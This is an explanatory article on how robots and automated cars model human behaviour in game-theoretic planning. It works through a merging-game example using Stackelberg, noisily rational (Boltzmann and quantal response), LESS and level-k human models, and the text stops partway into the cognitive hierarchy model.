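# Planning for people who do not play optimally in game-theoretic human-robot interaction

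## What does a robot assume when it plans as if a person were playing a game?

In game-theoretic human-robot interaction, a robot chooses its movements by treating an encounter with a person as a game, meaning a situation where each side's best action depends on what the other side does. Much of the work concerns automated cars among human drivers, since merging, overtaking and crossing a junction all have this structure, but the same mathematics applies to a robot arm handing someone a mug. The robot needs a human model, which is the rule its planner uses to predict what the person will do. The standard model assumes that the person sees what the robot is doing and picks whatever action is best for them. People do not reliably behave this way, and a good deal of research since the mid-2010s has focused on human models with weaker assumptions.

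### Why cautious robots get stuck

Planners for automated cars traditionally forecast where the surrounding vehicles will go, then look for a path that avoids them. Burger, Fischer and colleagues call this predict-then-plan in *Interaction-Aware Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Automated Vehicles using Bi-level Optimization*. The forecast does not depend on what the robot decides to do, so the planner treats other drivers as moving obstacles that never make room for it. For example, a robot car on a slip road may need to merge into a dense lane of traffic. If no gap is long enough when every car in the lane holds its forecast speed, the only plan without a collision is to wait, and the robot will keep waiting for as long as the traffic stays that dense.

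*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes the driving that results from planning around fixed forecasts as defensive and opaque. Dragan, who also worked on that paper, gives two familiar examples in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017), cars that never manage to merge onto a highway and cars that get stuck at four-way stops. Roboticists call the general failure the frozen robot problem, after Trautman and Krause's 2010 work on robots moving through crowds. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) adds that planning around fixed forecasts can sometimes also be unsafe.

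Human drivers often get into a dense lane by starting to move over, which prompts the driver behind to ease off. A game-based planner accounts for that reaction by predicting what the person will do as a function of the robot's own plan. On a poster for the 2016 paper, Sadigh and colleagues compare the two kinds of planner. The car that treats the person as an obstacle merges behind them, while the interactive car merges ahead and expects them to brake. Researchers call this effect influence. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) defines a robot as influencing a person when its behaviour changes what the person does and also raises the robot's own reward.

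### The merging game

In a game, the state describes the world at one moment. In the driving simulator that Sadigh's group used, the state of each car is four numbers: two coordinates, a heading and a speed. An action is something a player can do at that moment, such as steering or accelerating. Each player has their own reward, a number that scores the result for that player. A driver's reward might add points for speed and for keeping to the lane, and subtract many points for a collision. Since a collision depends on both cars, neither driver can work out the value of an action without predicting what the other will do.

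In the smallest useful example, each side has two actions. A robot car wants to enter a lane where a person is driving. The robot can merge or wait, and the person can yield or go. Each cell of the table lists the robot's reward first and the person's second.

| | Person yields | Person goes |
|---|---|---|
| Robot merges | 4, 2 | −20, −20 |
| Robot waits | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |

The robot and the person would each rather pass first, but both strongly want to avoid a crash, and if both wait they waste time. A predict-then-plan robot that forecasts that the person will go always waits and gets a payoff of 1.

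A best response is the action that gives a player the highest reward, given what the other player does. If the robot merges, the person gets 2 by yielding and −20 by going, so yielding is the best response. If the robot waits, the person gets 4 by going and 0 by yielding, so going is the best response. The robot should merge if the person yields, which gets it 4 instead of 0, and wait if the person goes, which gets it 1 instead of −20.

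A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. The merging game has two equilibria in which the players choose definite actions. In one, the robot merges and the person yields, with payoffs (4, 2). In the other, the robot waits and the person goes, with payoffs (1, 4). In a third equilibrium, both players randomise. The robot merges with probability 2/13 and the person yields with probability 21/25, which leaves each indifferent between their two actions. Both do worse than in either of the other equilibria. The robot expects 0.16, the person expects about 0.31, and they crash roughly one time in forty.

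The definition of a Nash equilibrium doesn't determine which of these three the players will choose. If the robot plays its strategy from the first and the person plays theirs from the second, the robot merges, the person goes, and both get −20.

The ambiguity disappears once somebody moves first. In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to an action, and the other, the follower, responds after seeing it. The leader chooses by predicting the follower's best response to each action. If the robot leads, it predicts that the person will yield if it merges, giving the robot a reward of 4, and go if it waits, giving the robot 1, so it merges. If the person leads, they predict that the robot will wait if they go, giving the person 4, and merge if they yield, giving the person 2, so they go. The leader therefore gets 4 in either case, while the follower gets 2 if it is the person and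 1 if it is the robot. The resulting pair of choices is called a Stackelberg equilibrium. Here it always coincides with one of the two definite Nash equilibria, and the order of play gives a reason to expect that one.

The follower may have several equally good responses, so the definition needs a rule for breaking ties. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (September 2026) uses the common one, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, which breaks ties in the leader's favour. The merging game has no ties, so it doesn't need this rule.

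### Plans fixed in advance and plans that react

A real merge takes several seconds, and the players can change their minds during it. An open-loop plan is a sequence of actions fixed at the start, such as steering left for one second and then straightening. A feedback strategy is a rule that gives an action for every possible state. For example, a car following one might drift left, then pull back if the other car has not slowed by the time the gap closes to ten metres.

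The difference can reverse the outcome. Suppose the robot can start to merge and still withdraw without penalty after seeing whether the person slows down. If the person holds their speed, the robot will withdraw, because a payoff of 1 is better than −20. A person who foresees this holds their speed and gets 4. Under an open-loop plan, the merge is a fixed trajectory with no option to withdraw, so the person can only yield or crash. The leader's advantage therefore comes from a commitment that the other player can see and believes, not merely from starting to move.

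Feedback play is closer to real traffic but much harder to compute, because the planner must work out what to do in every joint state of the two cars, and the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Fisac and colleagues split the problem in two. A feedback game with simplified car dynamics covers the next few seconds, and a detailed open-loop planner handles stretches that typically last under a second. The value from the longer game is added to the short-term planner's reward.

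Sadigh's group used model predictive control, a compromise that needs less computation. The robot makes an open-loop plan over a short horizon, carries out only the first action, observes the new state and plans again. This lets it react to surprises. But it computes each plan as though it would carry out every step, so the plan never accounts for the value of being able to abandon it partway.

### A planning problem inside a planning problem

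The 2016 method is a Stackelberg game with the robot as leader, played over trajectories instead of single actions. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, her doctoral dissertation, sets out the steps in full. Write $x^0$ for the current state, $u_R$ and $u_H$ for the robot's and the person's sequences of actions over the horizon, and $R_R$ and $R_H$ for the total rewards that those sequences earn. The planner takes a candidate plan $u_R$ and solves the person's problem with that plan held fixed:

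$$u_H^*(x^0,u_R)=\arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x^0,u_R,u_H)$$

It then scores the candidate by what the robot would earn if the person responded in that way, and looks for the candidate with the best score:

$$u_R^*=\arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x^0,u_R,u_H^*(x^0,u_R)\big)$$

In the merging game, the robot has only two actions to compare. If it merges, the person's best response is to yield, and the robot earns 4. If it waits, the person's best response is to go, and the robot earns 1. So the robot merges. With continuous steering and acceleration, there are infinitely many candidate actions, and each requires a separate optimisation to find the person's best response. This optimisation inside the robot's own is why the method is called nested, or bi-level, optimisation.

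The planner needs a way to improve a candidate without trying all the others, and for that it has to know how the person's best response shifts when the robot's plan changes slightly. Sadigh obtains this by implicit differentiation. At a best response, small changes in the person's actions no longer raise their reward, so the slope of $R_H$ with respect to $u_H$ is zero. When the robot's plan moves a little, the person's actions must move just far enough to bring the slope back to zero:

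$$\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R}=-\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial u_H\,\partial u_R}$$

The robot's total gradient then has two parts: the direct effect of its plan on its own reward, and the indirect effect its plan has on that reward by changing what the person does. A predict-then-plan robot has only the direct part. Influence comes entirely from the indirect part, so nobody has to program a car to nudge or signal.

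However, the search is local, improving a plan in small steps, so it can settle on a good way of waiting without finding that merging is better. Burger and colleagues solve the same kind of nested problem by replacing the person's optimisation with the mathematical conditions that any optimum must satisfy. This leaves a single but awkward problem to solve. To make the conditions sufficient for an optimum, they first have to simplify the person's problem by linearising its constraints and approximating its objective with a quadratic.

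Sadigh gives three reasons for not computing a Nash equilibrium, and Dragan gives much the same ones. The first is computational, since neither player in the full game knows the other's reward, and in 2017 Sadigh knew of no method that could solve such a game with continuous states and actions. The second is that a planner may find several equilibria, as in the merging game, and then has to guess which one the person has in mind. The third is that people do not solve games in everyday tasks. The Stackelberg form assumes only that they take the robot's plan as given and do well against it. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) adds a related reason, which is to avoid the infinite regress in which the car reasons about the driver, who reasons about the car, and so on.

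The computational argument has weakened since. Burger and colleagues cite several driving planners that compute Nash equilibria, and the 2025 survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* describes a controller for a three-lane highway that combines Nash and Stackelberg play. According to the survey, nested optimisation is also computationally demanding. But faster solvers don't help a planner choose between equilibria or show whether drivers compute them at all.

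Sadigh's group tested the method on ten licensed drivers in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the control condition, the robot car was rewarded only for driving safely and quickly. In the other condition, it was also rewarded for having a particular effect on the person, such as slowing them down. The car then merged in front of participants, who drove significantly slower than in the control condition. In a second scenario, the car straddled two lanes and participants moved into a third. At an intersection, it backed up slightly and more participants went first. These effects were in the planned direction, but the real drivers did not match the simulated driver who followed the human model exactly. The results are good evidence that people react to a robot car and that a planner can use their reactions. They are much weaker evidence that people optimise, because nearly any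 sensible human model would predict that a driver brakes when a car cuts in ahead.

A robot that can count on people to brake can also exploit them. In a simulation by Burger and colleagues, the robot car's preferred speed was 10 metres per second, and that of the person in the next lane was 15. The robot optimised only its own objective, so it changed lanes immediately, and the person had to slow down and stay behind it. One remedy they propose is to plan for a weighted sum of both players' interests. Applied to the merging game, with weight α on the person's reward and 1 − α on the robot's, this makes merging worth 4 − 2α and waiting 1 + 3α, so the robot lets the person go first once α exceeds 0.6. Another remedy is to cap how hard the robot may force someone to brake. Both remedies change the robot's objective but not its model of the person, so the robot is still just as certain that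 the person will yield if it merges.

### Five assumptions

That certainty rests on five assumptions, and each can fail on an ordinary road.

1. The robot knows the person's reward. Sadigh's group estimated it by inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that looks for the reward under which recorded behaviour is most probable. The recordings came from a single driver, and the planner then treated the estimate as true of everyone. *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) simply assumes that the car has access to the driver's cost function. In the merging game the prediction of a yield depends on the −20. A driver who is sure that the robot will brake at the last moment might put the value of going at 3, and then going is their best response.

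2. The person sees the robot's plan or predicts it correctly. Sadigh starts from a weaker idea, that the person extrapolates from what the robot has done so far, and then sets this extrapolation equal to the robot's true plan on the ground that the horizon is short. Fisac and colleagues consider that hardly realistic for anything but very short horizons. A driver glancing at a phone responds to a robot that is still waiting, and goes.

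3. The person optimises exactly. The human model makes no allowance for error, and the stakes make no difference to it: someone who gains 22 points by yielding and someone who gains a hundredth of a point both yield with certainty. There is an oddity here. When Sadigh's group learned the reward from recordings, they treated the driver as noisy, with better trajectories more probable but not certain. The planner then dropped the noise. Restoring it is the most direct repair.

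4. The person acts second. The method never allows for a driver who means to go first and expects the robot to give way, which Fisac and colleagues criticise as treating people as pure followers. Some planners can take either role, but somebody still has to assign it. In *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* a binary input tells the controller whether its own car leads.

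5. The person always responds in the same way. This is a fixed human model, one whose rule of response does not change with experience of the robot. Sagheb and colleagues identify it as a general feature of game-theoretic planners, although a driver whom the same car has cut off several times may well stop yielding.

The assumptions are separate, so correcting one does not correct the others. A planner might learn each driver's reward perfectly and still be wrong about who is going first. The method also deals with one person at a time. In *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People*, each robot car models its effect on a single driver and treats everyone else's actions as fixed.

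### Bounded rationality

Economists argued about the same kind of idealised person sixty years earlier. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon, a political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, described the "economic man" of standard theory. This man has clear and extensive knowledge of his surroundings, stable preferences, and enough skill in calculation to find the best option open to him. The follower in a Stackelberg planner closely resembles him. Simon wanted to replace economic man with a chooser whose reasoning fits the information and computing capacity that people actually have. This idea is now known as bounded rationality, a term from his later work for decision-making limited by time, information and computation.

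Simon also proposed a mechanism in which a person sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, examines the options one at a time and stops at the first that is good enough. Someone selling a house can set an acceptable price and take the first offer that meets it, without estimating every offer that might still come. The standard rises when the person finds good options easily and falls when good options turn out to be scarce.

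Suppose that such a person in the merging game is content with any reward of at least 0 and thinks of yielding first. Yielding brings them 2 if the robot merges and 0 if it waits. Both rewards are good enough, so they yield without considering going. A best-response model correctly predicts that they will yield if the robot merges, but it also predicts that they will go if the robot waits. This error has no effect if the robot intends to merge anyway. But the courteous robot with α above 0.6 waits to let the person through, so both cars stand still.

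Simon's argument rules out exact optimisation as a general description of people, but it does not provide a single replacement. People can fall short of optimal play because they make slips, look only a little way ahead, or misjudge a risk, and each of these leads to different behaviour on the road. In *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior*, Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2021) still counted how to model bounded rationality among the open questions for game-theoretic driving.

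The nested optimisation works with any of these. Sagheb and colleagues write the person's response as a general function $g(s^0, a_R)$ of the starting state and the robot's actions, and the best response is just one choice of $g$. Dragan describes an early alternative from a study of robot handovers. The human model was short-sighted and assumed that the person would take a mug in whichever way was most comfortable at that moment, even if they would have to twist their arm or change their grip to put it down. The robot still searched over its own actions and predicted a response to each. It held out the mug so that the easiest grip at the handover would also be a good one for putting the mug on the shelf.

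## How can a planner represent a person who chooses noisily?

The smallest change to the best-response model is to let the person make mistakes, with costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. Noisily rational choice does this with one formula. If the robot takes action $a_R$, the probability that the person takes action $a_H$ is proportional to exp(β × its reward):

$$P(a_H\mid a_R)=\frac{e^{\beta R_H(a_R,a_H)}}{\sum_{a}e^{\beta R_H(a_R,a)}}$$

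The sum in the denominator runs over every action the person could take, so the probabilities add up to one. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the person favours better actions. At β = 0, every action is equally likely. As β goes to infinity, the probability of the best action goes to one, so the model reduces to the best response. Roboticists usually call this model Boltzmann rationality, while economists call it logit quantal response and often write λ instead of β.

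The person's choice probabilities depend only on differences in reward. When one of two actions is better by $d$ points, the person chooses it with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta d})$. At $\beta = 0.1$, someone who gains 22 points by yielding does so 90% of the time, while someone who gains a hundredth of a point does so barely more than half the time.

A value of β can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten and dividing β by ten leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged.

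### How noise changes the robot's choice

In the merging game, the person is 22 points better off yielding than going if the robot merges, but 4 points better off going if the robot waits. The robot averages its own reward over the person's possible actions.

| β | Chance that the person yields to a merge | Robot's value of merging | Robot's value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −8.0 | 0.50 |
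| 0.05 | 0.75 | −2.0 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.6 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 3.7 | 0.69 |
| infinite | 1 | 4 | 1 |

At β = 0.1, the robot should merge, because merging earns 0.90 × 4 − 0.10 × 20, or about 1.6, while waiting earns about 0.6 (the person goes 60% of the time, and otherwise both cars stand still). At β = 0.05, the robot should wait. The better choice switches near β = 0.082, where the person yields to about 86% of merges. A planner that assumes the person plays a best response merges in every row of the table.

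The nested optimisation that Sadigh's group used needs one alteration. The robot scores a candidate plan by its average reward over the person's possible responses instead of by its reward under the single best one:

$$u_R^*=\arg\max_{u_R}\;\mathbb{E}_{u_H\sim P(\cdot\mid u_R)}\big[R_R(x^0,u_R,u_H)\big]$$

This takes more computation because the planner needs the whole distribution of responses. If it estimates the average from only a few sampled responses, it can easily miss the one in ten that ends in a crash and overrate the merge.

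One explanation for the noise is that a driver misjudges the value of each option by a random amount and then takes whichever looks best. If the misjudgements are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the choice probabilities follow the formula exactly. *Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Yu, Salfity and colleagues, 2022) starts from this account. Under it, a driver with β = 0.1 judges the options very poorly, because the error on each one has a standard deviation of about 13 points in a game where yielding and crashing differ by 22.

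Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, point out that the random term can also represent things the person cares about that the model leaves out. If a driver refuses to yield because there is a patient in the back seat, the formula treats that deliberate choice as an error.

### A noisy follower who sees the robot's plan

The calculation in the table treats the person as the follower in a Stackelberg game, who chooses noisily but is fully informed about what the robot is doing. Roth, Reig and colleagues (2019), in *A Robot's Expressive Language Affects Human Strategy and Perceptions*, had 40 people play this role against a humanoid robot called Pepper. In each of 35 rounds, a participant chose one of eight gates. The screen showed each gate's reward, penalty and the probability that the robot had placed a guard there, so participants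 could work out each gate's expected value.

The robot made encouraging remarks to some participants and discouraging ones to others. The value of β that best fitted the choices was 0.58 with encouragement and 0.51 with discouragement, so one extra point of expected value multiplied a gate's odds of being chosen by about 1.8 in the first group and 1.7 in the second. Roth and colleagues conclude that the discouraging robot made people play less rationally, but the evidence is shaky. Among the participants who went on to play a second session, the first-session value was lower with encouragement (0.23) than with discouragement (0.39).

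It is safer to conclude that β varies between groups and over time. The fitted value was 0.77 for online workers who had played the same game in an earlier study, and it rose over the rounds in both of Pepper's groups. In the merging game, a drop of about a third, like the one from 0.77 to 0.51, would take β from 0.1 to below the robot's switching point, so a planner that used a β fitted to one group of drivers could merge in front of another group when it should have waited. Some robots therefore estimate β during the interaction and treat a low value as a sign that the human model itself is wrong.

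### When both players are noisy

The second use of the formula is for two players who choose at the same time. In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) studied players who both choose noisily and allow for each other's noise. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player's choice probabilities are the noisy response to the other's. McKelvey and Palfrey prove that such an equilibrium always exists.

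Let $p$ be the probability that the robot merges and $q$ the probability that the person yields. On average, merging beats waiting by $25q-21$ points for the robot, and yielding beats going by $26p-4$ points for the person. An equilibrium has to satisfy both of these equations together:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(25q-21)}},\qquad q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(26p-4)}}$$

At β = 0.1 the only solution is for the robot to merge about 38% of the time and the person to yield about 64% of the time. They crash in roughly one encounter in seven. Against this person, merging is worth −4.6 to the robot and waiting is worth 0.36, so a robot free to choose should wait. In the noisy-follower calculation at the same β, merging was the better choice because the person saw the merge before responding, which gave them a strong reason to yield. Here the person knows only that the robot merges 38% of the time. A planner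 that fits β under one of these assumptions and plans under the other can choose the wrong action.

An automated car also has no reason to choose at random. If only the person is noisy, with β = 0.1, and the robot best-responds, two outcomes are stable. In one, the robot merges and the person yields 90% of the time. In the other, the robot waits and the person goes 60% of the time. These are noisy versions of the two pure-strategy Nash equilibria, so the noise does not determine who goes first.

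Modeling both players as noisy does better, because enough noise leaves a single equilibrium. The merging game has one equilibrium at β = 0.1, but three again by β = 0.5. Yu and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique under a condition on the players' costs, which the merging game does not meet because its players share an interest in not colliding. McKelvey and Palfrey show that the logit form still selects one Nash equilibrium in almost every game, by starting from random play at β = 0 and following the solution continuously as β rises. In the merging game, this path ends with the robot merging and the person yielding. However, this method assumes that both players have the same β, and it gives no reason to think that a real driver would settle on the same outcome.

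Quantal response equilibrium often fits what people do in laboratory games, including auctions, bargaining and coordination games, far better than Nash equilibrium does. But Haile and colleagues show that a good fit can mean very little, because an analyst who may choose the noise distribution freely can find a quantal response equilibrium that reproduces any pattern of behaviour in any single game, even when the noise has to be independent across actions.

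The logit formula assumes that noise is drawn independently from one fixed distribution, which rules out some patterns of choice, and how many depends on the game. In the merging game with a separate β for each player, the formula can match any observed frequencies as long as each player picks its better action more than half the time. A more demanding test is to fit β on one game and then predict behaviour in a related game with different payoffs. Failures can also show what the model is missing. Haile and colleagues mention an experiment where independent, identically distributed noise could explain the choices only after the analysts also allowed for risk aversion.

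### Noisy players in continuous motion

Cars choose repeatedly among many actions. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1998) deals with games played as a sequence of moves. *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games* (Mehr, Wang and Schwager, 2021) extends the idea to several players who steer and accelerate continuously over many time steps. At each step, a player computes the expected cost (the reward with its sign reversed) of each possible action from that step to the end, averaging over what the others may do. The player then chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(−cost). The equilibrium is a set of feedback strategies that satisfy this rule for every player at every step.

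Mehr and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to an ordinary Nash equilibrium of an altered game, in which each player's cost goes down with the entropy of their strategy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over actions. The entropy term acts as a bonus for being unpredictable, which players weigh against the cost of bad actions. The weight on this bonus is 1/β. A very large weight makes everyone act at random, and a weight of zero restores the Nash equilibria of the original game. The paper sets the weight to one for all players, so it does not explore people who differ in how noisy they are.

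Because of this equivalence, existing methods for Nash games can be used. When the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic, the game has an exact solution, computed backwards from the last time step. Each player's action follows a normal distribution. Its mean is the action a noise-free player would take, and its spread is narrower the more steeply the cost rises away from that mean. A driver in this model therefore controls the car more precisely when a small error would raise the cost sharply.

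Real driving is not linear, so the general method starts with a guess at everyone's trajectories and builds a linear-quadratic approximation around it. It solves the approximation, moves the guess part of the way towards that solution, and repeats. Like Sadigh's planner, it finds a local solution that depends on the starting guess.

Mehr and colleagues used the solver mainly to recover people's costs from recordings. They adjusted the weights on features such as speed and closeness to other cars until the simulated equilibrium resembled the recorded behaviour. In their first test, two or three simulated agents avoided each other on the way to their goals. The method recovered the costs much better than a baseline that learned each agent's costs separately and treated the others as obstacles. However, the simulated agents followed the noisy equilibrium by construction, so this test can't show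 how well the method works on people.

The second test used 87 merges recorded at one highway on-ramp in China. Traffic was slow, with merging cars averaging 3.3 metres per second. The game model treated the merging driver and the driver behind as the two players. Over five seconds, it predicted positions better than the obstacle baseline and about as well as the intelligent driver model, a standard hand-designed model of how one car follows another. It was the most accurate model for both cars' average speeds but the least accurate for the gap between them, predicting an average of 8.7 metres when the true average was 7.4. Neither test involved a robot driving among people.

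### Options that are nearly the same

The formula gives every option its own weight, so its predictions depend on how finely the planner divides the person's possible actions. In the merging game at β = 0.1, when the robot merges, yielding is worth 2 to the person and has weight $e^{0.2}$, about 1.22. Going is worth −20 and has weight $e^{-2}$, about 0.135, so the person yields with probability 0.90.

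Now suppose a programmer splits "go" into two options, holding speed and speeding up very slightly, with the same rewards as before. The person has three options with weights 1.22, 0.135 and 0.135, and the probability of yielding falls to 0.82. Merging is now worth −0.35 to the robot. Waiting is worth 0.75, because the split also makes the person more likely to go when the robot waits. The robot now waits instead of merging, although the driver and the road are the same. Splitting "yield" instead would raise the probability of yielding to 0.95 and make merging look better than it is.

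The Boltzmann model inherits this problem from a choice rule that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 for choices among a few distinct options. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) argues that the problem is normal in robotics, because there are infinitely many trajectories and most have close neighbours. Someone who can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, by equally good paths, should choose each side half the time. With two more equally good paths on the right, the Boltzmann model cuts the probability of going left to a quarter.

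Their remedy is a model called LESS, short for Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections. It divides each trajectory's weight by a measure of how many similar trajectories there are:

$$p(\xi)\;\propto\;\frac{e^{R(\phi(\xi))}}{\int s\big(\phi(\xi),\bar\xi\big)\,d\bar\xi}$$

Here $\xi$ is a trajectory and $\phi(\xi)$ is a list of its features, such as its length and its distance from an obstacle. The similarity $s$ is greatest when two trajectories have identical features and falls along a bell curve as their features differ more. The curve's width determines how different two trajectories must be to count as separate options, and LESS sets it automatically from a sample of trajectories. In the three-option merging game, if the two ways of going are identical, each has its weight halved and the probability of yielding returns to 0.90. If their similarity is half the maximum, each weight is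 divided by 1.5 and the probability of yielding is 0.87.

Bobu and colleagues tested the idea with 77 people online, who chose a path around an obstacle on a grid. One group had one good path on each side, and 47.5% of them went left. The other group, of 37 people, had the same path on the left and three good ones on the right, and 41% went left. Based on the first group's choices, the Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of the second group would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5%. The observed 41% differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. Neither model predicted that people would slightly prefer one of the three right-hand paths. This is decent evidence against counting every path separately, but it comes from one drawing and a choice with no time pressure.

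The correction also affects what a robot infers from watching someone. If a person demonstrates a path that has many near-duplicates, the Boltzmann model gives that path a low probability whatever the person wants, so the robot learns too little from it. If the path is unusual, the robot learns too much. In simulation, LESS recovered the demonstrator's preferences better than the Boltzmann model when LESS generated the demonstrations, and worse when the Boltzmann model did. So the advantage of LESS depends on people choosing the way it describes.

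Twelve people then guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, for example keeping it away from a laptop. A planner cannot consider every possible arm movement, so it compares the demonstration with a random sample of alternatives, and its conclusions may change with the sample. For the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent conclusions with samples of 10, 30 or 100 alternatives, but not with 300 or more. When the robot learned from all twelve demonstrations at once, LESS was less consistent than the Boltzmann model with the smallest samples. Bobu and colleagues do not know whether it was also less accurate, because they could not measure the participants' true preferences. They also acknowledge that the designer must choose the features LESS uses to judge how similar two movements are.

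### Errors that repeat

LESS corrects how probability spreads over the options in one choice, but it keeps the Boltzmann model's assumption that a person's errors on different occasions are independent. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, illustrate this assumption with a commuter who takes route A to work four days running although route B is shorter. The Boltzmann model still confidently predicts route B on the fifth day because, with the reward held fixed, its prediction depends only on the present state and not on what the person did before.

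Drivers who go when they should yield may do so out of habit. Suppose nine drivers in ten yield to a merging car 99% of the time and the tenth yields 9% of the time. A randomly chosen driver then yields with probability 0.90, the same as in the merging game at β = 0.1. After a driver has refused to yield once, the probability that they are one of the stubborn drivers is 0.91, and the probability that they will yield next time falls to 0.17. The value of merging drops from 1.6 to about −16. A Boltzmann planner with fixed β still assigns merging a value of 1.6, however many times the same driver refuses.

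Laidlaw and Dragan therefore apply the exponential formula to whole policies, where a policy is a rule that gives the person's action probabilities in every state:

$$P(\pi)\;\propto\;e^{\beta J(\pi)}$$

$J(\pi)$ is the average total reward of policy $\pi$. The robot begins with this distribution, which favours good policies but includes many flawed ones. Each time the person acts, the robot uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of policies that would have produced that action. If the person walks round an obstacle on the right, policies that go right become more probable, and the robot expects the person to go right again.

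There are too many possible policies to list, so a neural network represents them. The network takes the current state and a vector of random numbers and returns action probabilities. Each vector corresponds to a different policy. Laidlaw and Dragan train the network to produce policies that earn high reward while differing from one another as much as possible. They then train a second network on thousands of simulated episodes to predict the next action from the actions so far. Training both networks requires no human data, provided that the designer knows the person's goal.

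The new model was tested on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players share a kitchen and deliver soup. In all three kitchens, the Boltzmann model predicted people's actions no better than random guessing. The new model predicted them almost as well as behaviour cloning, which imitates recorded players and had trained on human play in the same kitchens. It did this by adapting within a single episode of under three minutes. The players' goal was clear, so a wrong reward cannot explain the Boltzmann model's failure.

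There is weaker evidence that better predictions help a robot work with people. Laidlaw and Dragan trained robot partners on each human model and paired them with a simulated player that imitated people. Partners trained on the new model scored higher than those trained on the Boltzmann model in every kitchen. But partners that could remember the person's earlier actions did hardly any better than those that could not, so the improvement did not come from adapting to the individual, which was the main reason for modelling repeated errors. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that policies with memory may be hard to train.

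The new model still assumes that people are close to optimal most of the time. Each policy also stays fixed throughout an episode, so the model can recognise a driver who never yields, but not one who stops yielding in response to the robot's behaviour.

*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the single β with a function β(s) of the state. The model can then represent a driver who is reliable on an open road and erratic in a dense merge. This is easier to compute than a distribution over policies, but the prediction in any state still does not depend on what the person did before. Also, as long as β(s) is not negative, the better action is always at least as likely as the worse one, so this model would also predict that the commuter takes route B.

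## How can a planner represent a person who thinks only a few steps ahead?

A driver can choose badly because they predict the robot wrongly. A driver who goes because they expect the robot to wait has picked the best action given that belief, but if the robot merges, both cars crash. Such a serious mistake is rare under a noisy-choice model but can be common under level-k reasoning, where the error comes from the person's belief about the other player.

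In this model, a level-0 player follows some simple rule without considering what the other player will choose. A level-1 player assumes that the other is at level 0 and plays the best response. A level-2 player plays the best response to a level-1 player, and so on. Everyone above level 0 therefore assumes that the other player reasons exactly one step less.

Economists developed the idea alongside experiments such as the guessing games that Rosemarie Nagel reported in 1995. In a typical version, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players who pick at random average 50, so a level-1 player picks 33 and a level-2 player picks 22. As the level rises, the choice approaches 0, the Nash equilibrium.

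People rarely reason many steps ahead. *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) cites experiments on guessing and coordination games in which levels 1 and 2 were the most common. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation* (Li, Oyler and colleagues, 2016) stops at level 2 because level-3 players are very rare in experiments. *CHARMS* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of about 1.5 steps. This evidence comes from laboratory games, so it does not establish how far ahead a driver thinks during a manoeuvre they have made thousands of times.

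### The merging game, level by level

Suppose that a level-0 player assumes the other will give way. A level-0 person then goes ahead, and a level-0 robot merges. The higher levels follow from these two choices.

| Level | The person expects the robot to | The person will | A robot at this level will |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | wait | go | merge |
| 1 | merge | yield | wait |
| 2 | wait | go | merge |
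| 3 | merge | yield | wait |

A level-1 person expects a level-0 robot to merge, and yields because 2 is better than −20. A level-2 person expects a level-1 robot to wait because the robot thinks the person will go. So the level-2 person goes, as the level-0 person does, but after more steps of reasoning.

In the merging game, each extra step of reasoning switches a person's choice between going and yielding, because the best response to a player who goes is to yield, and the best response to one who yields is to go. Unlike the guessing game, where more steps bring a player closer to the only equilibrium, the merging game has more than one.

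Two players get past each other smoothly if one is at an odd level and the other is at an even level. If both are at level 1, they both stand still, and if both are at level 2, they crash. So in this game the robot only needs to know whether the person's level is odd or even. *Adaptive Robust Game-Theoretic Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sankar and Han, 2019) uses this to simplify the planner by keeping only levels 0 and 1, since a level-2 driver would behave much like a level-0 driver. It calls level 0 aggressive and level 1 cautious, and uses the probability that the robot assigns to level 0 as a continuous measure of aggressiveness.

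### Expecting a mixture of levels

The cognitive hierarchy model, which Camerer, Ho and Chong published in 2004, drops the odd assumption that a player is certain everyone else reasons exactly one step less than the player does. A player at level k instead expects the other to come from a mixture of all the lower levels and best-responds to that mixture.

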